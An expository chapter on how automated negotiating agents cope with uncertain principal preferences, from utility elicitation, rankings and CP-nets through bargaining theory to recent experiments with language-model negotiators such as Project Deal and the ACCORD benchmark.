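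A drawback of this rule is that the agent's choice now depends on its past as well as on the deals available. A second agent with the same preferences that had never seen the $12,450 offer could accept $12,500. The first agent has to keep a record of its negotiations, and by refusing to go back, it acts as if the manager had chosen the longer warranty. The rule also needs an exception. If the dealer withdraws the 24-month deal, $12,500 with 12 months may be the best deal left, and refusing it would hurt the firm.

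These drawbacks seem acceptable for a negotiating agent, which usually keeps a record of offers anyway. Completing the manager's preferences has a drawback too. An agent that values the warranty at $2,670 can't be led through a circle of trades, but if the manager would never have agreed to that figure, a dealer can profit by selling the firm a warranty at $2,600.

### A mediator with partial information

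A set of possible functions can also help someone who knows little about either party. *Mediation with incomplete information* (Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera) considers a mediator who watches two parties exchange offers and wants to suggest a deal that both would prefer to their tentative compromise.

The mediator learns from the offers. Negotiators usually start with terms that favour themselves and then concede, so the mediator assumes that each party prefers its earlier offers to its later ones, its own offers to the compromise, and the compromise to anything the other side proposed. Suppose the firm first offers $11,000 for a van with 12 months of warranty and then $12,000 with 24 months. If the mediator knows the firm's scores for each price and warranty but not its weights, the first offer can be the better one for the firm only if

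0.75*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.5*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*),

where *w* is the weight on price. So *w* must be at least 0.55. Each further offer can narrow the range.

Sarabando and colleagues compare three ways of using the weights that remain possible:

- The mediator can check all of them. A deal is "surely" better than the compromise if it is better for both parties under all possible weights, and "possibly" better if it is better for both under some.
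- The mediator can pick weights near the middle of the possible range for each party and treat them as correct.
- The mediator can draw thousands of possible weights at random and count how often a deal comes out better. If all possible weights are equally likely, this estimates a probability.

They illustrate the methods with a builder, Nelson, who is negotiating with a retail chain, Amstore, over the price, design and completion time of a new store. There are 70 possible deals. The parties have reached a compromise that is worth 63 points to Nelson and 54 to Amstore, although the mediator doesn't know these values. A lower price, a basic design and two more days would give Nelson 75 points and Amstore 61. The mediator has seen the offers, and each party has also named two pairs of deals that it considers about equally good.

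When the mediator knows the parties' scores on each issue but not the weights, the 75–61 deal is the only one certain to be better for both than the compromise, and all three methods lead to it. When the scores are unknown too, no deal is certain to be better, and checking every possibility leaves 15 candidates. Using the middle values leads first to a deal that Nelson would reject, because it is worth only 57 points to him, and then, after he refuses, to one worth 72 and 63. Random draws favour two deals almost equally, one of which would leave Nelson a point worse off than the compromise.

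The cautious method is never wrong as long as the parties' statements are true and consistent, but it often yields few recommendations. The other two always produce a suggestion, but Sarabando and colleagues show that additional true information can turn a correct suggestion into a wrong one. They recommend using the cautious method to discard deals and one of the others to choose among the rest.

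Inconsistent statements can leave no possible weights. A party might also lie by rejecting a good proposal in the hope of a better one. The mediator would then discard that party's true weights, and later proposals could be worse for it. Sarabando and colleagues expect this risk to discourage manipulation, but they concede that parties could still gain from simple misrepresentations. Their example also gives each party an exact utility function that only the mediator doesn't know, so it doesn't test the method on people who are unsure of their own preferences.

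### Efficient deals

A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Without knowing the weights or the scores, the mediator could not classify any of the 70 deals as efficient or inefficient. The true utility functions still divided the deals into efficient and inefficient ones, and further questions could have revealed which were which.

Real gaps in the parties' preferences change which deals count as efficient. Suppose a 24-month warranty costs the dealer $2,000 to provide, so the dealer earns the same from selling the van for $13,000 with the warranty as for $11,000 without it. If the firm valued the warranty at exactly $2,670, the deal without it would be inefficient, because adding it for $2,000 would help the firm at no cost to the dealer. If the firm valued it at $1,500, the deal with the warranty would be inefficient. But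 if the manager can say only that the warranty is worth between $1,000 and $3,500, neither deal is better for the firm, and neither makes the other inefficient.

As the gaps widen, more deals count as efficient, so an agent achieves less by finding one. The surplus is also no longer a single amount, since the value the warranty adds could be anything from a loss of $1,000 to a gain of $1,500. Two parties with large gaps can make every change they both consider an improvement and still settle on a deal that either might reject after more thought.

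## Negotiating from rankings without known numbers

A manager who can't say what a warranty is worth may still know which of two vans is the better deal. Several researchers have built agents that start from such comparisons. The principal ranks some of the possible deals, and the agent bargains with that ranking as its only information about the principal's preferences.

### What a ranking leaves open

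Suppose a firm is buying parts at one of two prices, with one of two delivery times. It ranks the four deals from best to worst: cheap and fast, cheap and slow, expensive and fast, expensive and slow. If its utility function is additive and *w* is the weight on price, the cheap, slow deal is worth *w* and the expensive, fast one is worth 1 − *w*. The ranking therefore only narrows *w* to somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

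The exact value of *w* matters when the agent makes an offer. Suppose the supplier would accept the cheap, slow deal with probability 0.3 and the expensive, fast one with probability 0.8, and that failing to agree is as bad for the firm as the worst deal. The agent then has to compare 0.3*w* with 0.8(1 − *w*), and should offer the cheap, slow deal if *w* is above about 0.73 and the other if it is below. The firm's complete ranking of the possible deals isn't enough for the agent to tell which to offer.

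Ranking more closely spaced deals narrows the range. If the van buyer's agent knows the firm's scores for each price and warranty but not the weights, it can use the firm's ranking of all fifteen deals to place the weight on price between 0.58 and 0.67. For example, the firm prefers paying $12,000 with a 24-month warranty to paying $10,000 with no warranty, so the 24-month warranty must be worth more than $2,000. It also prefers paying $10,000 with no warranty to paying $12,000 with a 12-month warranty, so the 12-month warranty is worth less than $2,000. Since the 12-month warranty is worth 70% as much as the 24-month warranty, the 24-month warranty must be worth less than about $2,860.

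But even a ranking of every deal contains no information about the firm's preferences between gambles. Cubing all of the firm's utilities doesn't change its ranking of the van deals, but it can change which offer is best. In the earlier example of a final offer, proposing $13,000 had a higher expected utility than proposing $12,000, by 0.52 to 0.49. With the cubed utilities, proposing $12,000 is slightly better, by 0.148 to 0.146. An agent that assumes additive utility will never consider the cubed function, because it isn't a sum of separate scores. The designer's assumption of additivity then determines the offer, although the firm has said nothing to support that assumption.

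### Turning comparisons into numbers

In *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues propose an agent that estimates an additive utility function from a ranking of some of the deals. They combine each weight and score into one unknown, the part-utility that an option contributes to a deal. The van negotiation has eight part-utilities, five for the prices and three for the warranties.

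Each comparison gives the agent an inequality. If the manager prefers $12,000 with 24 months to $10,000 with no warranty, then

*φ*($12,000) + *φ*(24 months) − *φ*($10,000) − *φ*(none) ≥ 0,

where *φ* is the part-utility of an option. The agent may not be able to satisfy every inequality, so it adds a slack variable to each one. This is a number, zero or more, that makes up any shortfall. The agent then looks for the part-utilities that need the least total slack. Because the inequalities and the total contain only sums of unknowns, this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software can solve quickly.

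The agent could satisfy all the inequalities by setting every part-utility to zero, which would be useless. To prevent this, Tsimpoukis and colleagues also have the principal name the best possible deal, and they fix its utility at 1.

This way of estimating preferences is much older. In 1973, V. Srinivasan and Allan Shocker used linear programming to estimate weights from comparisons, but their method required known scores. The UTA methods, which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Jean Siskos introduced in 1982, estimate the scores too, but the person has to rank all the sample deals in one list. The newer program can also use comparisons that don't form a single list.

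Slack can reveal contradictory answers, but only if the inequalities rule out ties. The published inequalities allow them, so an agent could value every deal at 1 and satisfy any set of answers without slack. A designer can fix this by requiring the preferred deal to be better by at least 0.01. Suppose a manager then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three differences in utility add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and the answers produce a total slack of at least 0.03.

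Slack doesn't reliably pinpoint errors in the user's judgment, although Tsimpoukis and colleagues say it can. In the example, the agent could remove the contradiction by rejecting any one of the three answers, and the program doesn't show which to reject. The manager may not even have made a mistake. A firm that pays on delivery might want cheap parts quickly and expensive parts later. Its preferences are consistent, but no additive function fits them, so the program would produce slack.

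### Tests on simulated energy trades

Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that trade electricity within a cooperative. The households negotiate how much energy to buy or sell in each time period, up to 3 kWh either way, and whether it is green or conventional. With two time periods there are 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 possible deals, and with four there are 4,802. (The paper's charts give totals of 147 and 7,203, which would fit three types of energy.)

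A simple baseline method gave each option points according to how high the deals containing it ranked. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each length of ranking and measured accuracy in three ways: the correlation between the estimated and true utilities, the correlation between the two rankings of all the deals, and the largest error for any deal.

The linear program did far better than the baseline. After about 50 comparisons in the larger negotiation, roughly 1% of those in a full ranking, the estimated ranking was almost perfect. The smaller negotiation needed nearly as many comparisons. The larger one has 49 times as many deals, but the agent has to estimate only 30 part-utilities for it, compared with 16 for the smaller one.

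The estimated numbers were less reliable than the estimated order. Even when the agent had a complete ranking, only the correlation between the rankings reached 1.

In a bargaining test, the agent conceded quickly to an opponent that never accepted, so every session lasted the full 180 rounds. The researchers measured how far the agent's target utility in each round was from the target it would have had if it had known the true function. After 50 comparisons, the differences over the whole session added up to 0.120 with the linear program and 2.564 with the baseline. The linear program was clearly more accurate, but even the baseline was off by an average of only 0.014 per round. Because the opponent never agreed to anything, the test doesn't measure how much a principal would lose from either method's errors.

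The simulated users also had additive utility functions and ranked the deals without mistakes, but many students in the Inspire experiments put even clearly described preferences in the wrong order.

### Preferences that depend on other issues

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can represent preferences that an additive function can't. It lists a person's preferences on each issue and allows them to depend on other issues. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2014), in *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities*, give an example of a traveller choosing a holiday:

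- **Hotel:** the sea is better than historic sites, which are better than mountains.
- **Season:** winter is better in the mountains, and summer is better elsewhere.
- **Length:** in winter, shorter is better, from one to three weeks. In summer, two weeks is best, then three, then one.

Each statement applies when everything else stays the same. The agent can therefore rank one holiday above another if a series of single-issue changes, each an improvement, leads from the worse to the better. For example, two winter weeks in the mountains are better than two summer weeks there. But no such series connects two summer weeks in the mountains with three winter weeks there, so the network doesn't rank them.

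To use an ordinary bargaining strategy, the agent has to fill these gaps. Aydoğan and colleagues propose several ways to do this, and the simplest is to count steps. The agent starts from the worst holiday, one summer week in the mountains, and counts the steps in the longest series of improvements leading to each other holiday. The best holiday, two summer weeks by the sea, is nine steps away, so the agent divides each count by nine to get a utility. A winter week near historic sites is five steps away, so its utility is 5/9, or 0.56.

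Two winter weeks by the sea are also five steps away, so they get the same utility. The method therefore treats the two holidays as equally good, although the traveller never said they were and the network doesn't rank one above the other.

Aydoğan and colleagues prove that it at least preserves every preference the traveller stated. Another of their methods, adapted from the web-page ranking algorithm PageRank, has no such guarantee. In their worked example, it gives one summer week by the sea a utility of 0.750 and three weeks 0.738, although the traveller prefers three weeks.

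Ten students and staff at two universities supplied preferences for a larger test, with six issues and 216 possible holidays. Each person gave both a CP-net and a numerical version of it, and they found the numbers harder to provide. The agent first proposed its favourite holiday and then worked down the list, while its opponent made random offers above a minimum utility. After 1,000 negotiations, the researchers used each person's numerical preferences to score the agreements.

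| Agent's information | Average utility | Lowest utility | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net, counting steps | 0.96 | 0.74 | 24 |
| Full numerical preferences | 0.97 | 0.84 | 43 |
| None (random utilities) | 0.82 | 0.62 | not reported |

The CP-net agent lost very little on average, and did at least as well as the fully informed agent in 58% of the negotiations. It probably finished sooner because it treated so many holidays as equal, which made it more likely to accept an offer. But its worst result was clearly lower than the fully informed agent's, and a principal with only one holiday to arrange may care about that more than the average.

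The test was also fairly easy, since an uninformed agent still averaged 0.82. In a second test, a party-planning problem with 768 possible arrangements, the uninformed agent averaged only about 0.62. The CP-net agent still came close to the fully informed one, with about 0.90 against 0.91.

### The 2019 competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is an annual contest that began in 2010. In 2019, its main league gave each agent a ranking of a limited number of deals instead of a utility function. The agents didn't know their opponents' preferences or strategies either, according to ANAC's *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*.

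*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers took additive utility functions from existing scenarios, generated rankings from them and hid the functions. Each of the 21 agents negotiated with every other agent five times in each scenario. The organisers scored the agreements with the hidden functions, so an agent could lose points by misjudging how much better one outcome was than another, even if it had the order right.

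AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.76, followed by KakeSoba with 0.74 and SAGA with 0.73. The last-placed agent averaged 0.32. A separate fairness prize, based on the product of the two sides' utilities, went to winkyAgent, which had placed seventh on its own utility.

The leading agents all began by estimating a utility function. AgentGG used frequency statistics, winkyAgent adjusted its estimates step by step to reduce their error, and SAGA used a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate functions, keeps those whose rankings best match the supplied ranking, and combines them into new candidates.

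The organisers concluded that an agent can reconstruct enough of the true function from a partial ranking. The high scores support this, but the organisers don't report how the same agents would have done with the full function, so the loss from having only a ranking is unknown. Differences in bargaining skill must also explain some of the gap between the best and worst agents.

Another league of the competition used the board game Diplomacy, in which players know they want to win but the game is too complex for them to calculate what a deal is worth. In the first round, each entry played with copies of itself against a program that didn't negotiate, and none of the five entries scored higher than that program. Rankings wouldn't have solved this problem, because the players already knew their priorities but couldn't reliably predict the consequences of a deal.

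For 2020, the organisers planned to give agents in the main league much less information at the start and let them accept a penalty to learn more about the ranking. They also planned to let people choose their own preferences in the league where agents bargain with people.

### Learning how to bargain from a ranking

*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) presents ANESIA, an agent for the same kind of problem. Before a negotiation, ANESIA generates 20 candidate utility functions and improves them over 200 rounds, looking for the one whose ranking best matches the principal's partial ranking.

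The agent also learns a bargaining strategy from practice negotiations. The designers supply a template that divides the negotiation into phases and offers several tactics for each. Training determines when each phase starts and which tactics the agent uses. In one learned strategy, the agent conceded little for the first 40% of the negotiation. It then proposed deals it estimated to be efficient, and in the last 10% it made small changes to the opponent's latest offer. This training used the true utility functions to measure success, so a designer needs some principals whose preferences are already known.

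Bagga and colleagues checked the estimated functions in eight scenarios, with two sets of preferences in each. When the principal ranked 10% of the deals instead of 5%, the estimated order became more accurate in all sixteen cases. But the numbers became less accurate in thirteen of them, by the measure of cardinal inaccuracy also used in the Inspire experiments. The search rewards a function only for putting deals in the right order, so a longer ranking doesn't necessarily improve the numbers.

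ANESIA then played against eight agents from the competitions of 2017 to 2019. When it reached an agreement, its average utility was 0.95, higher than any opponent's. Bagga and colleagues base their claim that it outperformed the others largely on this result. But ANESIA reached agreement in only 51% of negotiations, and its average utility over all of them was 0.66, compared with 0.74 for FSEGA2019, which also had only a partial ranking.

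This tournament gives some indication of how much full knowledge helps, because the agents from 2017 and 2018 knew the true utility functions. The best of them averaged 0.76, barely more than FSEGA2019, and the worst averaged 0.45. The agents used different strategies, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but strategy evidently made more difference than exact knowledge of the principal's utilities.

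### Bargaining theory without numbers

These agents estimate utilities because their strategies depend on them. In 1969 Lloyd Shapley showed that, for two parties, no acceptable rule for choosing a fair bargain can use their rankings alone.

Suppose two parties are dividing $100 and get nothing if they disagree. A rule like Nash's depends only on the utilities that each possible deal would give them. If each party's utility is its fraction of the money, the two utilities add up to 1. Now let the first party's utility be *x*² when its fraction is *x*, and the second party's be 1 − *x*². The utilities still add up to 1, so the set of possible utility pairs is unchanged and the rule must choose the same pair. But both parties still rank the deals as before, so a rule based on rankings must also choose the same division of the money.

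These requirements conflict. If the rule gives the first party a utility of 0.5, that party gets $50 under the first description and about $71 under the second. The answers match only if *x* = *x*², which means one party gets everything.

A rule based on the money itself can divide it equally. Equal division is harder when the parties are negotiating price, warranty and delivery time together, because there is no obvious way to halve the whole deal.

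Another way to avoid Shapley's result is to use a short list of deals, so that each party always has a next-best one. In a procedure that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour called fallback bargaining, both parties move down their rankings at the same speed until they reach a deal that both have listed. Five van deals are better than the fallback for both the firm and the dealer. After three steps, the two sides have two deals in common, $12,000 with 12 months and $13,000 with 24 months, and the rankings don't determine which to choose.

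The result also depends on which deals are on the list, including deals that neither side ends up with. Suppose someone adds $11,900 with 24 months, which becomes the firm's favourite and the dealer's least favourite. The firm now takes one step longer to reach $13,000 with 24 months, so after three steps the only deal in common is $12,000 with 12 months, and the firm gets the cheaper van.

With three parties, a rule can work from rankings even if the parties can divide the money in any way. Shapley and Martin Shubik developed one that starts from the parties' fallbacks. It finds an amount for each party such that any two could have their amounts if the third got only its fallback. If the parties are dividing $100, each fallback is zero and each amount is $50. The rule then repeats the step with $50 in place of the fallback, which leaves $25 each for the other two. Further steps give $37.50,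 $31.25 and so on, approaching an equal split of $33.33. Each step depends only on which deals are possible and how the parties rank them. With two parties, the same steps alternate between $100 each and nothing, and never settle.

In 1992, Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson stated the Nash solution for two parties without using utilities. In their version, a deal is the solution if, whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get a different deal, the other would take the same risk to keep the original.

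In the van case, the Nash solution is $13,000 with a 24-month warranty. The firm would rather have a 60% chance of paying $12,000 on the same terms, and otherwise use its fallback, than pay $13,000 for certain. But the dealer would also rather have a 60% chance of getting $13,000 than accept $12,000, so the firm's demand fails. If the original deal were $12,000, the dealer would prefer a 40% chance of $13,000, and the firm would rather pay $13,000 than have only a 40% chance of keeping the lower price, so $12,000 isn't the solution.

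This version doesn't need numerical utilities, and it applies even to people who violate the independence axiom. But the parties have to compare gambles as well as deals, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities. The principal would still have to answer the kind of question that people answer inconsistently in experiments.

### Estimating a function or doing without one

All the agents that bargain from rankings assign a number to every deal, but some depend on the exact values more than others. A designer can test how much an agent depends on them by changing the numbers without changing their order.

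The holiday agent would make the same offers if the utilities changed but the order of the holidays didn't, since it only moves down a list. Aydoğan and colleagues in effect tested this, because two of their methods gave the holidays different utilities in the same order and produced identical results. In practice, this agent bargains without a cardinal utility function, but it can't decide whether a better deal is worth a greater risk of refusal.

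ANESIA and the energy-trading agent would change their behaviour, because both compare deals with a numerical target. Both agents estimate a utility function, and a wrong estimate can cost their principals money, as a wrong answer in an interview can. Ranking deals is easier for the principal than choosing weights and scores, but the designer then has to make assumptions about whatever the ranking leaves out.

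A designer could combine the two approaches by starting with a ranking and asking about gambles only when the order doesn't settle the choice. In the van case, fallback bargaining left two deals, $12,000 with 12 months and $13,000 with 24 months. Suppose the agent knows that the dealer would gain two-thirds as much from the first as from the second. To apply Nash's rule, it needs to ask the manager only one question: would the firm rather pay $13,000 for the longer warranty, or take a two-thirds chance of getting the $12,000 deal and otherwise buy from the rival dealer? If the manager prefers the $13,000 deal, the agent should choose it.

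## Preferences stated in words or changed during the talks

An agent that asks its principal a question partway through a negotiation still assumes that the principal's priorities stay the same, but something the other side says may change them. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, point out that most negotiating agents can't allow for this, because they exchange only offers and treat preferences as settled in advance. That may be reasonable for choosing a phone service by its price per minute, but it is less reasonable for talks between a trade union and an employer, who may lack information, the time to process it, or a settled view about a proposal that is new to them.

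In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange arguments as well as offers. An argument is information that justifies one side's position or may change the other's. If a union's agent rejects a new pension plan, it can explain that its members also want shorter hours, so that the employer's agent doesn't waste time redesigning the pension. An employee can support a request for a raise by listing the year's achievements. A manager can bring working hours into talks that had been only about salary. Either side can also promise a reward or make a threat.

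These arguments affect a utility function in different ways. The union's explanation improves the employer's estimate of what the union wants but does not change the union's preferences. A threat makes refusing less attractive. An added issue is harder for an agent with a fixed function to handle. If the van dealer offers to lend the firm a replacement van during repairs, a function that scores only price and warranty gives the loan no value, so someone has to extend the function.

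### New facts and new priorities

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, work through an example in which an argument could reverse a buyer's ranking. The buyer wants a safe car and cheap spare parts, which are worth 18 and 12 to him. Either car would cost him 10 in the same units. He believes that the Volvo is safe but has expensive parts, and that the Toyota has cheap parts but is less safe. His utilities are therefore

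18 − 10 = 8 for the Volvo, and

12 − 10 = 2 for the Toyota.

In fact, the Toyota is just as safe. If the seller convinces him of this, its utility to him rises to 18 + 12 − 10 = 20 and he should buy it. If the two sides only exchange offers, he will keep trying to buy the Volvo.

The buyer's ranking has changed only because his belief about the Toyota has changed. Safety is still worth 18 to him and cheap parts are still worth 12. Expected utility can handle a change in belief. If he thinks the Toyota is safe with probability *p*, its expected utility is 2 + 18*p*, which exceeds the Volvo's 8 when *p* is above one third. The seller therefore only has to raise *p* above one third, which doesn't require proving that the Toyota is safe.

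The buyer should also consider why the seller is making the argument. Suppose he starts with a *p* of 0.25, which makes the Toyota worth 6.5. If this seller always mentions safety when a car is safe, and also claims it for half of the cars that aren't, hearing the claim should raise *p* to

0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

The Toyota is then worth 9.2, so he should switch to it. If the seller makes the same claim about every car, the buyer learns nothing from it and should still prefer the Volvo.

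Now suppose a friend persuades the buyer that he worries too much about safety, and the value he places on it falls from 18 to 10. The Volvo is now worth 0 and the Toyota 2. His ranking reverses again, although he has learned nothing new about either car. The original utility function can't produce this result, because the function itself has changed. The model that Rahwan and colleagues use excludes this possibility, since each agent knows exactly what each of its desires is worth. Their example shows a good reason for agents to share information, but it doesn't show that utility is unstable.

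Designers can make agents less sensitive to new facts by choosing carefully what the utility function scores. A function that scores safety and running costs can stay the same after the seller's argument, while one that gives the Volvo 8 and the Toyota 2 needs new numbers.

Some arguments are hard to classify. An employee's list of achievements might inform the manager about how productive the employee will be, or persuade the manager that past effort deserves a reward. Sierra and Debenham add that the speaker's standing matters, since a Nobel laureate can change people's views more than a peer can. An agent acting for someone else should probably treat facts and priorities differently. It can revise its estimate of the breakdown rate when the dealer produces good evidence, but if the dealer argues that peace of mind is worth more than the firm thinks, the agent should refer the question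 to the manager. Otherwise the dealer could talk the agent into paying for something the manager doesn't want.

### Instructions in ordinary sentences

Agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, can exchange reasons and take instructions in everyday language. The firm's manager could write, "Get us a reliable van for around $12,500, and only give up the warranty if the saving is large." The agent could then start bargaining at once, without any weights, scores or lotteries.

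But the manager hasn't said how large the saving must be. If the dealer offers the van for $11,000 without a warranty or $13,000 with a 24-month warranty, taking the cheaper deal implies that the warranty is worth less than $2,000 to the firm, and taking the other implies that it is worth more. Written instructions spare the manager from putting a dollar value on the warranty, but the model in effect sets one when it chooses, and that value may change if the dealer words the offer differently.

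Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this kind of delegation with real people and goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then traded for a week on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

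Anthropic judged the results by prices and a survey because the participants had no assigned utility functions. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This is some evidence that an agent can represent people acceptably after a short conversation. However, the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they were trading mostly cheap items with colleagues, at a median price of $12. There was also no comparison group in which people bargained for themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have done better without agents.

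One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste accurately, but a second snowboard is worth much less to most people than the first. Asking him one question before the purchase would probably have prevented the mistake. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents in practice without this kind of consultation.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, for example, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significant advantage from it after Anthropic accounted for their higher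 asking prices.

A seller doesn't need a utility function to know that $65 is better than $38. Yet people rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars, but the ratings suggest that people can be satisfied with an agent that is losing them money.

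### Bargaining for invented principals

Most experiments on these agents use invented principals, which lets researchers score every deal exactly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, warranty and delivery time. The researchers drew the buyer's and seller's utility weights at random for each trial. Each agent's instructions listed its own priorities as critical, important or flexible. In some trials, one or both agents also received the other side's list.

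Both agents used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model, and each condition had 100 trials. Utility ranged from 0 for the worst contract a party could feasibly accept to 1 for its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
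| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted. The averages appear to cover only completed deals, so they may understate the sellers' loss. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged, at 0.57 and 0.56.

The agents write out their reasoning before each offer, and in these notes informed agents often identified the other side's main priorities correctly and early. But they tended to make concessions without getting much in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior ended up with about the same price as sellers whose buyers had conceded those terms.

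Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down a concession and a demand before every offer. This didn't bring the agreements closer to efficient deals, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13% to 20%. When the researchers repeated the experiments with another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again helped the buyer, not the seller.

The first price proposed also mattered more than it should have. In 123 trials involving a sedan, the first price predicted the final price well, while the weights the two sides placed on price predicted it only weakly. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents adjusted their offers from the first number they saw instead of looking for good trades.

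The agents' instructions may partly explain this result. Their lists of priorities didn't include the weights, so two sellers with quite different weights on price could both have read that price was "critical". The instructions also stressed the importance of reaching a deal. Even so, the result should worry a designer who wants to replace weights with words. If a description omits how strong a preference is, an agent may rely on whatever number comes up first in the conversation.

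Giving the agents an exact utility function doesn't guarantee good bargaining either. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied negotiations over quantity and payment between a buyer with private information about demand and a seller without it. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, using profit as the utility function and putting its formula in the agents' instructions. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the players update their beliefs from each other's offers.

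The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before subtracting any cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. In the versions where delay was costly, it used up 21% to 34% of the surplus.

The division of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Two firms could therefore describe their interests with the same formula and get very different deals by using different companies' models.

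Patience had a still larger effect. The discount factors that Liang and Xu wrote into the instructions accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the surplus was divided. A principal can state a discount factor that differs from its real one. In Rubinstein's model, a firm that moves first gets about 53% of the surplus if both sides' factors are 0.9, but about 69% if the dealer believes that the firm's is 0.95. The best instructions for an agent may therefore misdescribe its principal, although this works only if the other side believes them. In the experiments, both sides knew the stated factors.

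Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, found that language models almost always reached agreement but made little profit. The models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers without knowing how much the buyers were willing to pay. The benchmark supplied the buyers' valuations and scored the sellers by profit. Across 7,500 negotiations, the models closed more than 99% of their deals. But the best model averaged $6,749 in profit, barely more than the $6,572 from random pricing and less than half of the $14,774 from a simple rule for making concessions. Lei gave the models no training or examples for the task, and they might do better with either.

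The sellers in Lei's experiment knew their priorities because their only goal was profit. In all three experiments, the agent receives its preferences before the bargaining begins. The results can show whether it pursues those preferences well, but not whether it would represent a real manager, whose preferences it would first have to find out.

### Preferences that come up along the way

*ACCORD* is a benchmark for how well agents find out what a user wants. *ACCORD* (2026) describes 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel bookings, each with several preferences that the user doesn't state at the start. There is no opponent, so the agent only has to talk to its user and search a catalogue. Another language model, GPT-5.1, plays the user. The benchmark supplies the preferences and scores how well the purchase or booking meets them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models tested:

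| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping score | Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The user gives a shoe size only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | The user would like a king-size room but could do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The user wants a carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe only after hearing that some shoes have one | 0.23 | 0.65 |

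The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. Claude met every preference in only 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

An agent can ask sensible questions and still miss a triggered preference, because users can't mention something they haven't thought of. The agent has to describe the options and notice how the user reacts. *ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest for every model in both domains, but in the travel tasks, Claude did slightly worse on unachievable preferences.

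Instructing the models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve their results. With this instruction, Llama 3.1, the weakest model, asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

The simulated user's instructions already contain the wish for a carbon-fibre plate, along with a rule to reveal it only if the agent mentions the feature, so the user isn't forming a new preference. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, a different description of the shoes might have produced a different wish. *ACCORD* can't detect such an effect, because each task has a correct answer before the conversation starts.

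### Correcting the agent in words

An agent without a stated utility function is harder to check. The manager can work out from the van agent's weights what it would pay for a warranty, and a designer can test how other weights would change its choices. A language model has no such figure to look up. The designer could estimate one by having it choose between many pairs of deals, but as in an interview with a person, the answers might depend on the questions.

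A supporter of these agents could reply that the manager doesn't need the figure. If the agent proposes a deal and the manager answers, "That's too much for a warranty," the agent can go back and bargain for a better one. The manager can also mention something nobody thought to include in a utility function, such as a driver who needs an automatic gearbox.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this reply in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, with 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one version, the agent's instructions contained all of its user's private information, and it bargained alone. In another, it had to get this information from the user, could consult the user during the talks and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Each game had a utility function that determined the payouts, and the language model GPT-5.6 Terra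 played the user.

The payout rose by an average of 13.7% when the agent could talk with a user. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave substantive answers only at the start, and it disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". This supports the view that conversation can help an agent more than a complete description of its principal's preferences does.

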